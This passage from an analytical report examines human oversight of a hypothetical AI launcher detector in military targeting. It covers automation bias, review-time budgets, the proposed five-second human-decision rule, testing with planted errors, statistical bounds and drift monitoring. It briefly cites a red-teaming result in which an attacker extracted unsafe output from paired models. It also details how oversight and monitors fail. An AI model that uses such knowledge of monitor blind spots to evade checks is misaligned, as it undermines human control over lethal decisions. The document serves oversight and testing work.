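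The evidence for confidence displays is weaker. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but not when they were given information about its confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a display of high AI certainty raised about 200 people's confidence in their own decisions by roughly a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The type of explanation changed neither their confidence nor their reported reliance.

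A confidence score can also be wrong in a way that analysts cannot see. If engineers adjusted the launcher detector's scores on a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers, the scores would average about 98% on alerts that are correct only 31% of the time in the field. Stadelmann and colleagues note that better methods of estimating uncertainty often need a lot of computing power and specialist skill, and that many commercial systems lack them. A count of how many of the last 100 alerts proved correct may be more useful to an analyst than a score on each one.

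### How far the laboratory results carry over

These experiments are better evidence of which mistakes to expect than of how often they will occur. Most participants were civilians doing short tasks, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. They usually worked alone, whereas an analyst can consult colleagues but also has superiors who want targets.

The advice in many of these experiments was also wrong about half the time, so participants were often reminded to be careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Laboratory error rates may therefore underestimate operators' errors with a very reliable system. The launcher detector is wrong in two alerts out of three, so the greater danger there may be that analysts get used to rejecting alerts and dismiss a real launcher.

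Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce orders from superiors. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting error comes from the organisation. Improving the operator's screen would not correct that error.

### The time budget

Most of these measures take time, and a unit can calculate how much before it fields a system. A quick look at the source video might take two minutes per alert, or 9.6 hours a week for the detector's 288 weekly alerts. One analyst could easily do that.

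The weekly total is misleading if the alerts come in a burst, for example when the enemy moves its vehicles before an attack. If all 288 arrive within two hours and need an answer in that time, one analyst has 25 seconds for each, but a full check with a second camera or other imagery takes ten minutes.

| Time for each alert | Total for 288 alerts | Analysts needed if all arrive within two hours |
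|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 2 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 9.6 hours | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 48 hours | 24 |

Suppose analysts reject 90% of false alerts when they have two minutes but only 50% when they have 25 seconds. The shorter time would then raise the number of wrong vehicles on the target list from about 20 to 99. These rejection rates are invented, but a unit could measure its own.

A two-stage check uses the time better. Suppose a two-minute look removes 150 of the 198 false alerts without losing any real launchers. The remaining 138 alerts then get a full ten-minute check, which takes 23 hours. The two stages together take 32.6 hours, instead of the 48 needed to give every alert a full check.

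### Rearranging the check

Designers can have the screen play the video first, without a box or a score, and show the detector's output after the analyst has watched. This takes little effort and protects the analyst's first impression. But an analyst who knows that only flagged vehicles appear on the screen already knows the detector's recommendation.

One remedy is to mix in archived clips with known answers. Adding 72 to the week's 288 alerts would take another 2.4 hours, and analysts could no longer be sure that the detector had flagged the vehicle in a given clip. They would also get practice and immediate feedback, much as pilots do from simulated faults. The software would have to prevent any archived vehicle from reaching the real target list.

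A stronger measure is to make the analyst record a judgement before the detector's output appears. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people engage with the material before deciding reduced overreliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti that also favours making people verify an answer for themselves. The aircraft experiments do not show whether this works, because every participant answered before seeing the advice, leaving no group for comparison. Some participants still abandoned correct answers. According to *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, the timing of advice affects decisions in complex ways that researchers are only beginning to understand. Still, asking for a judgement first seems worth the few seconds it takes, if only because the log then shows how often analysts changed their judgement after seeing the detector's output.

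Ranking alerts helps when many arrive at once. An analyst who spends two minutes on each can examine 60 alerts in two hours. If the ranking is good, those 60 might include 40 of the 90 real launchers, whereas a random 60 would include about 19. The other 228 alerts must stay marked as unchecked, so that nobody strikes them or assumes they are harmless. Analysts may also treat the ranking as a recommendation and approve the top alerts too readily.

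Adding reviewers reduces errors only if they judge independently. Suppose each analyst approves 10% of false alerts and 90% of real launchers. One analyst would put about 20 wrong vehicles and 81 launchers on the list. If two analysts had to agree and their mistakes were unrelated, the list would contain two wrong vehicles and 73 launchers. Requiring agreement would therefore keep 18 wrong vehicles off the list but also leave off eight launchers. That is worthwhile near a town, but perhaps not if the launchers are about to fire. If both analysts look at the same misleading still, or the second can see the first one's answer, the number of wrong vehicles may stay close to 20.

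The unit can also slow the machine to the speed of its analysts. If one analyst spends two minutes on each alert, the last alert in the two-hour burst would wait more than seven and a half hours, and the launcher would probably have moved by then. Slowing the strikes makes more sense than delaying the alerts. Analysts could see every alert as it arrives, but no vehicle would be referred to the commander until someone had completed the check. Engineers could also raise the score needed for an alert, but the system would then miss more launchers.

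A unit with few analysts would probably do best to play the video first, ask for a judgement, send uncertain cases to a second analyst and block any strike on an unchecked vehicle. Explanations should point to something visible in the video, and the unit should leave out raw confidence scores unless its own trials show that they help.

### Speed and the five-second proposal

Witnesses in Washington warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for a hearing that day, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and research institutes, and mentioned concerns about the erosion of human control over life-and-death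 decisions.

The concern seems reasonable given staffing figures. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting software, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. Many of those staff probably never reviewed a target. But a unit that uses all of the saved labour to work faster will have few people left to notice mistakes.

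In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt, presumably including a naval gun firing at an incoming missile.

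ARI bases its five-second minimum partly on a laboratory study of automated driving by Lu, Coster and de Winter. By ARI's account, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. ARI calls the five-second minimum deliberately conservative and accepts that operators also need training, a good interface and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

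The proposal has two advantages. Inspectors could verify a five-second window, which they cannot do with "appropriate levels of human judgment". The proposal would also make autonomous attack an exception that someone has to justify, so an armed force could not drift into it by shortening the window a little with each update.

However, five seconds is a very weak safeguard for judgement. An operator has to decide what an object is and who is near it, whereas a driver looking up at a road needs to see where the other cars are. In the aircraft experiments, people had seven or ten seconds for a much simpler task, and some still followed wrong advice. ARI's minimum is also too short by its own reasoning, because ARI argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the operator cannot process and override a recommendation, which makes the difference between automatic and manual modes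 meaningless.

The rule would also have done little in the cases that motivate it. Patriot might well be exempt as a defensive system. ARI describes how, in the second Patriot accident of 2003, a tactical director ordered launchers to ready status as a preparation, which automatically triggered an engagement. Even if Patriot were covered, five more seconds would not have helped, because the director did not know the order would have that effect.

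The rule would also not cover the launcher detector, because an analyst nominates each vehicle and a commander orders the strike. Even if it did, the legal minimum would be five seconds per alert, and an analyst with 25 seconds would have five times that. One person could spend the minimum on each of the 288 alerts, approve them all in 24 minutes and still comply. Commanders might then mistake compliance for proof that someone had exercised judgement.

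Congress could keep the five seconds as a backstop and add a requirement specific to each system. Developers would have to find the shortest time in which trained operators, working at a realistic pace, still reject most planted errors, and the force would need a waiver to allow less. For the launcher detector, that time might be two minutes. For some weapons, no workable time may exist, and the force would then have to rely on limits set before launch or not use the weapon in that role.

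## Testing people and machine together before fielding

Testers can find the shortest workable review time only by having operators use the system. A developer can measure the launcher detector's 90% sensitivity and 2% false-alarm rate on stored video without an analyst, but those figures do not determine which vehicles go on the target list.

### Why the model's accuracy does not predict the team's result

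Suppose trained analysts, working at a realistic pace, reject 70% of the detector's false alerts and wrongly reject 10% of the true ones. These rates, like the detector's figures, are invented. Of the week's 90 true alerts, 81 reach the target list, along with about 59 of the 198 false ones. Precision rises from 31% to about 58%, while overall sensitivity, the share of all launchers that reach the list, falls from 90% to 81%. If the analysts approve everything, the list contains all 90 launchers and 198 other vehicles that the detector flagged, so the check takes time without improving the list.

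If engineers halve the false-alarm rate to 1%, the detector produces 99 false alerts a week and its own precision rises to 48%. But the remaining false alerts look more like launchers, and analysts reject only 40% of them, so about 59 still reach the target list. The analysts save about three hours a week, but the list is no better than before.

Singh (2025) reports a similar effect from a test bed for detecting roadside bombs. Changing only how the human fitted into the process significantly altered the results, although the AI's technical performance stayed constant. The effects of combining software can be just as unpredictable. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from a pair of models 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3%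 of the time.

IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, holds that testers must measure how the human and machine perform as a team, as well as how each performs separately. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO), separates four levels of testing: the model, the model within its system, the help it gives people in making decisions, and whole missions against realistic adversaries. A detector can do well at the first two levels and still fail to help people make decisions.

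Two US Department of Defense guidebooks cover parts of this work. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it would not apply to the launcher detector on its ground computer. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is more relevant and urges teams to test calibrated trust and human-machine teaming during development, because problems found later lead to costly rework.

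### The test plan in order

The plan starts with the choice of operators. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes operational testing as measuring whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in its planned environment. A briefing by the Department of Defense (2023) quotes an instruction that calls for actual operators to work through whole scenarios even earlier, in developmental testing. The detector's developers would be poor stand-ins, because they have spent months learning which vehicles it gets wrong. The test needs imagery analysts who have passed the detector course and a commander who receives their nominations.

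Next, testers set the length and pace of the test. A short test measures only how analysts perform while rested, so this one should run for full shifts, with long dull stretches and at least one burst of alerts like the one before an attack. Testers can then compare the analysts' decisions in the second hour with those in the tenth.

Most of the video should come from inside the operating limits, but some should show snow, low cloud or a view from above the permitted altitude. In those cases, an analyst who follows an alert has failed even if the alert leads to a correct identification of a launcher, because the unit should have stopped relying on the detector. To choose cases near the limits, the guidebook on autonomous systems recommends software that searches simulations for conditions where a model's output changes abruptly. Testers can then focus their live trials on those conditions.

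The fourth step is to plant machine errors. Testers insert false alerts and suppress some true ones, and they tell analysts that the test contains errors without saying where. The questions Larwood and colleagues ask about machine behaviour make a useful checklist for varying the errors:

- *Bias.* The detector flags every combine harvester.
- *Stability.* An alert flickers on and off as the camera moves slightly.
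- *Uncertainty.* An ordinary lorry gets a very high confidence score.
- *Robustness.* Performance falls away as haze thickens towards the edge of the permitted conditions.

The suppressed alerts test for errors of omission.

Errors in the test should be about as frequent as in real use, since analysts who see one every minute will be unusually alert. Reliable systems therefore take longer to test. At the detector's present error rate, an analyst sees 200 false alerts in about 290 alerts, or ten hours of two-minute checks. If only one alert in ten were false, seeing 200 false alerts would take 2,000 alerts and 67 hours.

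Testers then delay the video, drop the data link and cut the voice channel while a strike is pending. In one trial, an analyst withdraws a target nomination just as the link fails, and the team passes only if it holds off on the strike. The guidebook on autonomous systems calls this failure path testing and states that systems should fail predictably and safely.

After that, the detector should be tested against an adaptive opponent, as the Pentagon's directive already requires for weapons. The opposing team should get several rounds, so that it can learn from what the analysts missed. It may not need a copy of the detector. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (National Academies, 2025) reports that inputs crafted to fool one neural network often work equally well on others that do a similar task, even if they were trained on different data. An enemy could therefore practise its camouflage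 on a detector of its own. It could also overload the analysts by driving dozens of crane trucks through the sector at once.

Finally, testers run the same video through the detector without analysts and give it to other analysts without the detector. They need fresh analysts because anyone who has already seen the video may remember it. The invented results might look like this:

| Arrangement | Launchers on the list | Wrong vehicles on the list | Precision | Overall sensitivity |
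|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 198 | 31% | 90% |
| Analysts alone | 60 | 20 | 75% | 60% |
| Team, analysts approve everything | 90 | 198 | 31% | 90% |
| Team, as tested | 81 | 59 | 58% | 81% |

The team finds 21 more launchers than the analysts alone but also wrongly lists 39 more vehicles. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the list is used. If another drone inspects every vehicle on it, the extra launchers are probably worth the extra work. If the commander strikes straight from the list near a town, the unit would do better without the detector.

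### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what the test needs to show about the people. The results in the last column are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | Share of true alerts that analysts approve | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Correct rejection | Share of false alerts that analysts reject | About 139 of 198 (70%) |
| Time to detect a fault | Time from the start of a fault until someone reports it | Median 11 minutes; 4 of 20 faults never reported |
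| Success in taking over | Share of handovers in which the crew reaches the fallback safely within a time limit set in advance | 17 of 20 within five minutes |

Testers have to report the first two together. An analyst who rejected every alert would score perfectly on correct rejection and be right 69% of the time, but would never nominate a launcher. The overall approval rate is also a poor guide because, as Richard and colleagues point out, approvals increase both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine. They recommend measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording why. Testers who plant errors can tell the two causes of rising approvals apart, because they know which alerts the analysts should have rejected.

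Testers should include unreported faults in the result, because averaging only the 16 that someone noticed makes the team look faster than it was. They should also test takeovers under several time limits. Richard and colleagues find that in studies of remote supervision, the time available is consistently one of the strongest predictors of success and often matters more than experience.

These figures become more precise as more errors are planted. If analysts reject 14 of 20 false alerts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, too wide a range to tell a careful team from a careless one. If they reject 140 of 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%.

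### How much a clean test supports

Some failures should be so rare that a good test finds none. One example is a strike that goes ahead after an analyst has withdrawn the nomination. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If all 300 withdrawals in a test stop the strike, the testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% would fail. That may not be good enough for a unit that withdraws 20 nominations a week, because a 1% failure rate would mean about one strike every five weeks going ahead after its nomination was withdrawn.

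A single failure in the 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. To get back below 1%, the team would need about 475 trials in total with no second failure. If engineers fix the cause instead, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested different software.

The trials must also be independent. Showing one analyst 300 frames of the same truck is much closer to one trial than to 300. Even 30 analysts doing ten trials each may provide less evidence than 300 independent trials, because some analysts are more careful than others. If the correlation between one analyst's results is 0.1, a standard correction reduces the 300 trials to the equivalent of about 158 independent ones and raises the bound to 1.9%.

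The bound applies only to the conditions tested. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over ten kinds of weather and terrain and see no failures, the 30 trials for each kind support only a bound of 10% on its failure rate. The guidebook on autonomous systems estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations of conditions, so no programme can test them all. A claim that names its conditions is weaker but defensible, such as "in daylight, on dry roads, with a working voice link, fewer than 1% of withdrawals fail to stop a strike".

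AI agents, which plan and act over many steps, make the rule even harder to follow. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of them for battle management and promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues explain that an agent with a lasting memory changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has changed its software. Three hundred trials over two months would therefore test a series of slightly different systems. After reviewing 240 testing practices, they conclude that existing methods cannot support broad claims about such systems, though narrower claims may be possible as the methods mature. They leave open how to test whether people can supervise agents, partly because that requires experiments with human subjects.

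### The Center for Calibrated Trust

The Software Engineering Institute and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. At the time there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. In April 2025 the centre published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. The guidebook, by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice, emphasises the trustworthiness of the system and the trust of its operators, according to the research notes *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026).

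An Army laboratory did some of the centre's experimental work. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. The events progressed from a tabletop wargame to demonstrations, a virtual battlefield, force-on-force exercises and live fire with armed drones and four-legged robots. Researchers embedded with soldiers for a month, clipped cameras and recorders to their uniforms, and gave them questionnaires before and after training and missions. The virtual battlefield used terrain from the wargame and reproduced mistakes that operators and machines had made in earlier events. Other testers could also use mistakes from earlier events as realistic planted errors.

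The published results are limited. The researchers wrote their own questionnaire because existing ones came mainly from civilians and said little about combat. When they analysed the answers, the questions did not group together as expected if they all measured trust, and Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". Some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. In one live event, researchers assigned soldiers to groups with either a more successful or a less successful drone. This was a good way to test whether trust follows performance, but the event ended when all three drones had broken. One of the robots also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers using it completed a round of practice.

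The researchers were still analysing the recordings in 2025 and reported no finding on whether soldiers' reliance matched the systems' performance. Testers can copy the centre's methods, but its experiments do not yet provide a pass mark. The problems with the questionnaire are another reason to measure how operators respond to planted errors, especially since Holland and colleagues found that people's reliance on an aid can change while their stated trust does not.

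### The 2025 audit and the pressure for speed

*Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, compared Pentagon policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and getting continual feedback from users. The policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment contained some of these practices, but the policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The auditors also found no evidence that the programmes they examined had used the practices.

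The audit made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the armed services agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and most of the planned revisions were scheduled between the end of 2026 and January 2028. The rejected recommendation, which matters most for human oversight, would have required the Navy's testers to have agreements on how to get continual input from users. The Navy instead plans to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to join their test teams.

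GAO's audit covers weapons in general and does not examine whether operators can catch an AI system's errors. GAO argues that testing earlier would speed up delivery. Major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. They often cite problems found in testing as a cause of delay, but GAO says tests often reveal that a programme's plans were unrealistic from the start.

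The Pentagon has meanwhile reduced its oversight of testing. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the operational test office to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut civilian staff. A November 2025 memorandum called for less test oversight and simpler requirements. GAO did not assess the memorandum, which came out after GAO had sent its draft report to the Pentagon. Simpler requirements could free testers from paperwork, but a smaller office will find it harder to insist on a test that a programme manager wants to skip.

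### Fielding in stages

Each month of testing also leaves people exposed if the detector would help find launchers that are firing on their town. Some evidence comes only from use, because no exercise reproduces a particular enemy or the traffic on a particular road. The best argument for fielding early is that a limited version can start helping while testers continue to learn about it.

The launcher detector could first run in the background for four weeks while analysts search by eye and do not see its alerts. At the expected rate, it would produce about 1,150 alerts from real traffic, and nobody would act on them. The unit could then check whether the 2% false-alarm rate holds in the sector, provided that someone later establishes what the flagged vehicles were. This stage would not test how analysts behave once they rely on the alerts. In a second stage, analysts could work from the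 alerts, but the commander would strike a vehicle only if another sensor had confirmed it. The unit would move to normal use if the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection stayed close to those found in testing.

A trial can become normal use without anyone deciding that it should. The extra confirmation takes time, and after a few quiet weeks a commander may drop it. People living in the sector also bear some of the risk of a trial they never agreed to. The unit should therefore write down the conditions for each stage before that stage starts, and someone who is not responsible for the schedule should decide whether the unit has met them. Richard and colleagues similarly want conditions set in advance for when evidence expires, and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty.

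If time is short, a team should test fewer conditions thoroughly and approve the system only for those. A unit that needs the detector next month, for example, could approve it for clear days on dry roads and test it in haze and against netting later. Planting 200 false alerts among realistic traffic takes about ten hours of analysts' time, and 300 trials of the stop procedure take another ten if each lasts two minutes. Recruiting analysts and staging an opponent take longer, but these two tests are too short to delay a programme.

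Introducing a weapon in stages is harder if it can fire by itself, because its first mistake in limited use could kill someone. Such a weapon should begin with its release mechanism locked, while it logs what it would have attacked and a crew practises stopping it.

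## Detecting changes in data and performance after fielding

The hypothetical launcher detector's 90% sensitivity and 2% false-alarm rate were measured in one season, with one camera and against one enemy. The season, camera and enemy can all change after fielding, and the alerts on the analyst's screen may look the same. Smith therefore recommends continuous monitoring for distribution shift, a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data engineers used to train or test it.

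### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be the camera's image of a vehicle, and y be whether the vehicle is actually a launcher. p(x) describes how common each kind of image is, p(y) how common launchers are, and p(y|x) how likely a vehicle is to be a launcher given its image.

At harvest time, combine harvesters and dust fill the roads, which changes the distribution of input images, p(x), although launchers look the same as before. Engineers call this covariate shift. The detector then has to classify many images unlike those in its tests, and it may do so well or badly.

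Prior probability shift is a change in the base rate, p(y). For example, strikes may destroy most of the launchers. This lowers the base rate and therefore the detector's precision, even though the detector distinguishes launchers from other objects as well as before.

Enemy decoys change p(y|x), the probability that an object is a launcher given how it looks on camera. Engineers call this change concept drift. Suppose the enemy hides 50 of its 100 launchers in barns, where the drone cannot film them, and parks 50 convincing decoys on the roads. The camera still records 100 launcher-shaped objects among 10,000 vehicles. The detector flags 90 of these objects and 198 other vehicles, so the weekly total stays at 288 alerts. But only 45 of the alerts are now correct, so precision has halved from 31% to 16%.

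Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, sets out which of these changes a monitor can detect before anyone knows the true answers. A monitor can detect a change in the inputs and can partly detect a change in the base rate. It cannot detect a change in meaning if the inputs stay the same, and better software would not help, because the monitor receives the same data before and after the change. Solozobov checked this by simulating changes in about 590,000 payment transactions, some of them fraudulent. A combination of indirect indicators always detected the changes in the inputs but never detected a change in meaning when the inputs stayed the same.

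Real changes often combine more than one type of change. For example, if the enemy covers its launchers with nets that make them look like farm trailers, the mix of images changes slightly, and a trailer shape becomes more likely to be a launcher than before. The detector has not learned this, so its sensitivity falls.

### When a supplier updates the model

The system can also change while conditions in the field stay the same. A supplier may retrain the detector or alter the software that prepares the video. If a language model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may replace it without changing its name. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires that the government know about and approve material modifications, so someone in the government should hear about such updates, but the unit still has to find out what each update did.

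Horneman and colleagues warn that a new version of the data or the model can subtly affect other parts of a system. They advise teams whose models change often to consider how to record which model processed which input. Without that record, an analyst investigating a series of missed launchers cannot tell which version missed them.

The most direct check is to run the old and new versions on the same stored video before switching. Suppose the test team keeps clips of 500 launchers and each version finds 450 of them, so their sensitivity is identical. Comparing the results clip by clip might still show that the new version misses 30 launchers that the old one found, mostly in deep shadow, and finds 30 that the old one missed, mostly under nets. Analysts who have learned to look twice at nets would then be checking the wrong places.

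An update can also shift the confidence scores. If the new version gives every vehicle a slightly lower score and the unit keeps the old cut-off, the number of alerts will fall even though the model is just as good at distinguishing launchers from lorries.

For a language model that summarises patrol reports, the unit could keep a fixed set of old reports with known answers and test the model on it every day. A language model's wording often varies between runs, so the unit would first need to repeat each question several times to learn how much variation is normal. The unit should also keep the set from the supplier, because a model trained on the answers will do well on them whatever else has changed. This check detects only changes in the model, because the stored reports do not change with the war.

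### Comparing recent inputs with the test data

To detect changes in the war, many monitors compare recent inputs with a reference sample, such as the test data. A two-sample test can do this in four steps:

1. Software reduces each image to a short list of numbers, because comparing millions of raw pixels directly works poorly.
2. It measures the distance between the recent set and the reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one number at a time and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves.
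3. It mixes the two sets together, splits the mixture at random many times and measures the distance for each split.
4. It raises an alarm if the real distance is larger than, say, 95% of the random ones.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods for detecting shifts in data on several image datasets. Two-sample tests worked best when a previously trained classifier first reduced the data's dimensionality.

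Banks often use a simpler measure, the population stability index (PSI), to check whether this year's loan applicants resemble those in the data behind a credit model. The analyst sorts cases into categories and compares the shares:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of category i in the reference data and pᵢ is its share now. Suppose that cars made up 70% of the traffic in the detector's tests, lorries 25% and farm machinery 5%. At harvest time the shares are 55%, 25% and 20%. Cars then contribute 0.036 to the index, lorries 0 and farm machinery 0.208, for a total of 0.244.

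A value of 0.24 is an alarm under some rules of thumb but not others. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats anything above 0.2 as a significant change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.25 as the usual limit in credit scoring, but adds that such rules are hard to justify statistically. With very large samples, formal tests detect differences too small to matter. The index also becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the samples, as would happen when the first snowplough appears.

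A more serious limitation is that the size of a change in the inputs is a poor guide to how much it harms the detector's performance. If nets made every launcher look like farm machinery, only 1% of the vehicles would change category, and the index would rise by about 0.002. The detector could miss every launcher while the index stayed well below its alarm threshold. The decoys in barn country would not change the index at all.

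False alarms are common with small samples. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing had changed. With a limit of 0.2 and 50 cases a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. It did so on 29 days with 100 cases a day and on fewer than two with 200. Fifty cases split across ten categories leave about five in each, so the shares vary widely by chance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30 and detected most large changes. Maximum mean discrepancy, another test, gave almost no false alarms but also missed almost all changes. Singh recommends stricter thresholds for units that run many tests at once, but the detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without them.

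The launcher detector films over 1,400 vehicles a day, which is a large enough sample for the PSI. If a unit applied the PSI only to the 14 or so launchers among them, it would get a false alarm nearly every day. Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. If a unit tracks 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any given week, the chance of at least one that week is 64%, and analysts will soon stop reading the alarms.

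### Alarms on unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors check one image at a time and raise an alarm if it looks unlike the training data. Some use the model's uncertainty, on the theory that it is higher for unfamiliar images. Others measure how far the image lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation, where similar images should be close together.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that both ideas confuse how the model responds to an input with whether the input is unlike the training data. A launcher half hidden behind a wall may leave the model very uncertain, although the training data contained plenty of half-hidden launchers. A new decoy may get a confident score because it resembles a launcher in every respect the model learned to use. They conclude that these errors are built into the methods,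 and that larger models and more training data do not remove them.

The rarity of new vehicle types adds to the problem. If the unit sets the threshold so that 1% of familiar vehicles trigger the alarm, it will get about 100 false alarms a week. If the enemy then brings in five launchers of a new type and the monitor flags all five, someone has to find them among roughly 105 alarms.

These alarms are more useful for obvious changes such as snow, fog or a damaged lens, which affect nearly every image at once. A jump in the weekly share of unfamiliar images from 1% to 40% is hard to overlook, and it lets the system itself signal that conditions are outside an operating limit.

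### Tracking the number of alerts

A unit can also monitor the detector's output. Suppose the enemy's nets reduce the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 60%. It finds 60 launchers a week instead of 90 and still flags 198 other vehicles, so weekly alerts fall from 288 to 258.

A fall of 30 from a mean of 288 alerts a week could be ordinary variation. If alerts arrive independently, their weekly number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean. Here that is about 17, so the fall is less than two standard deviations.

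A cumulative-sum chart, which manufacturers use to detect small, lasting changes, adds up the evidence from successive weeks. To watch for a fall, the unit converts each week's count into standard deviations above or below the expected number and updates a running total:

yᵢ = (count in week i − 288) ÷ 17

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the size of the change the unit wants to detect. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot offset a later decline. When the total exceeds a limit h, the chart gives an alarm.

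With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a week with 258 alerts adds about 1.27 to the total. Four such weeks in a row bring it to 5.07 and set off the alarm. Real counts vary around 258, so the delay varies too. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, a chart with these settings takes 10.4 weeks on average to detect a fall of one standard deviation and 4.0 weeks to detect a fall of two. It would take between four and five weeks on average to detect the detector's loss of sensitivity. An ordinary chart that gives an alarm only when a single week is three standard deviations from normal would take about nine.

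Lowering the limit h shortens the delay in detecting a change but causes more false alarms. At h = 5, a chart that tracks both rises and falls gives a false alarm about once in 465 weeks, or nine years. Lowering h to 4 would shorten the delay by less than a week and produce a false alarm about every three years. That seems worthwhile for one chart, but less so for a headquarters that runs 200 charts, where false alarms would increase from one every two or three weeks to more than one a week.

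After a model update, the unit can start the running total at h ÷ 2 instead of zero. Two weeks with 258 alerts would then trigger an alarm, and the average time between false alarms would fall only from 465 weeks to 430.

These figures optimistically assume that traffic varies only as much as a Poisson distribution predicts. Vehicles travel in convoys, and clouds ground the drone for days at a time. If the real standard deviation were 34 alerts instead of 17, the chart would need about three months to detect the same loss. In that time, the detector would miss nearly 400 more launchers than expected.

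### Checking what the detector did not flag

An alarm from this chart would also be ambiguous. Alerts would fall from 288 to 258 either if the nets were working or if strikes had destroyed a third of the launchers, and a commander would naturally prefer the second explanation.

| In an average week | As tested | Sensitivity falls to 60% | A third of the launchers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers in the video | 100 | 100 | 66 |
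| Alerts | 288 | 258 | 258 |
| Correct alerts | 90 (31%) | 60 (23%) | 59 (23%) |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 40 | 7 |
| Launchers among 1,000 unflagged vehicles | 1.0 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

Even if the unit later checks whether each alert was correct, it cannot distinguish the two explanations, because 23% of alerts are correct in both. The detector's written exit condition would not help either. With 100 launchers on the roads, the share of correct alerts would drop below the 20% limit only if sensitivity fell below 50%.

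The difference is in the unflagged vehicles, which nobody looked at. When the detector works as tested, 10 of the 9,712 unflagged vehicles (0.10%) are launchers. After it loses sensitivity, 40 of 9,742 (0.41%) are launchers. If analysts audit a random 1,000 unflagged vehicles a week, they should expect to find about one launcher before the change and four after it.

Chance still affects the result. If the unit treats three or more launchers in an audit as an alarm, it will detect the loss in about 78% of weeks but also get a false alarm in about 9% of normal weeks. Requiring four reduces false alarms to about 2% but also reduces detection to 59%. Adding up four weeks of audits separates the two cases much better, because the unit would expect to find about four launchers if performance is normal and 16 if it has dropped. An audit of only 100 vehicles a week would be nearly useless, since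 it would usually find no launchers in either case.

Auditing 1,000 vehicles a week at two minutes each takes 33 hours, more than three times as long as a quick look at all the alerts. That is a lot of analyst time, but some of it can double as the practice analysts need in searching without the detector. The unit could also check more of the vehicles that scored just below the cut-off, where many misses are likely to be. It should still keep a random sample, because good camouflage may push a launcher's score close to zero.

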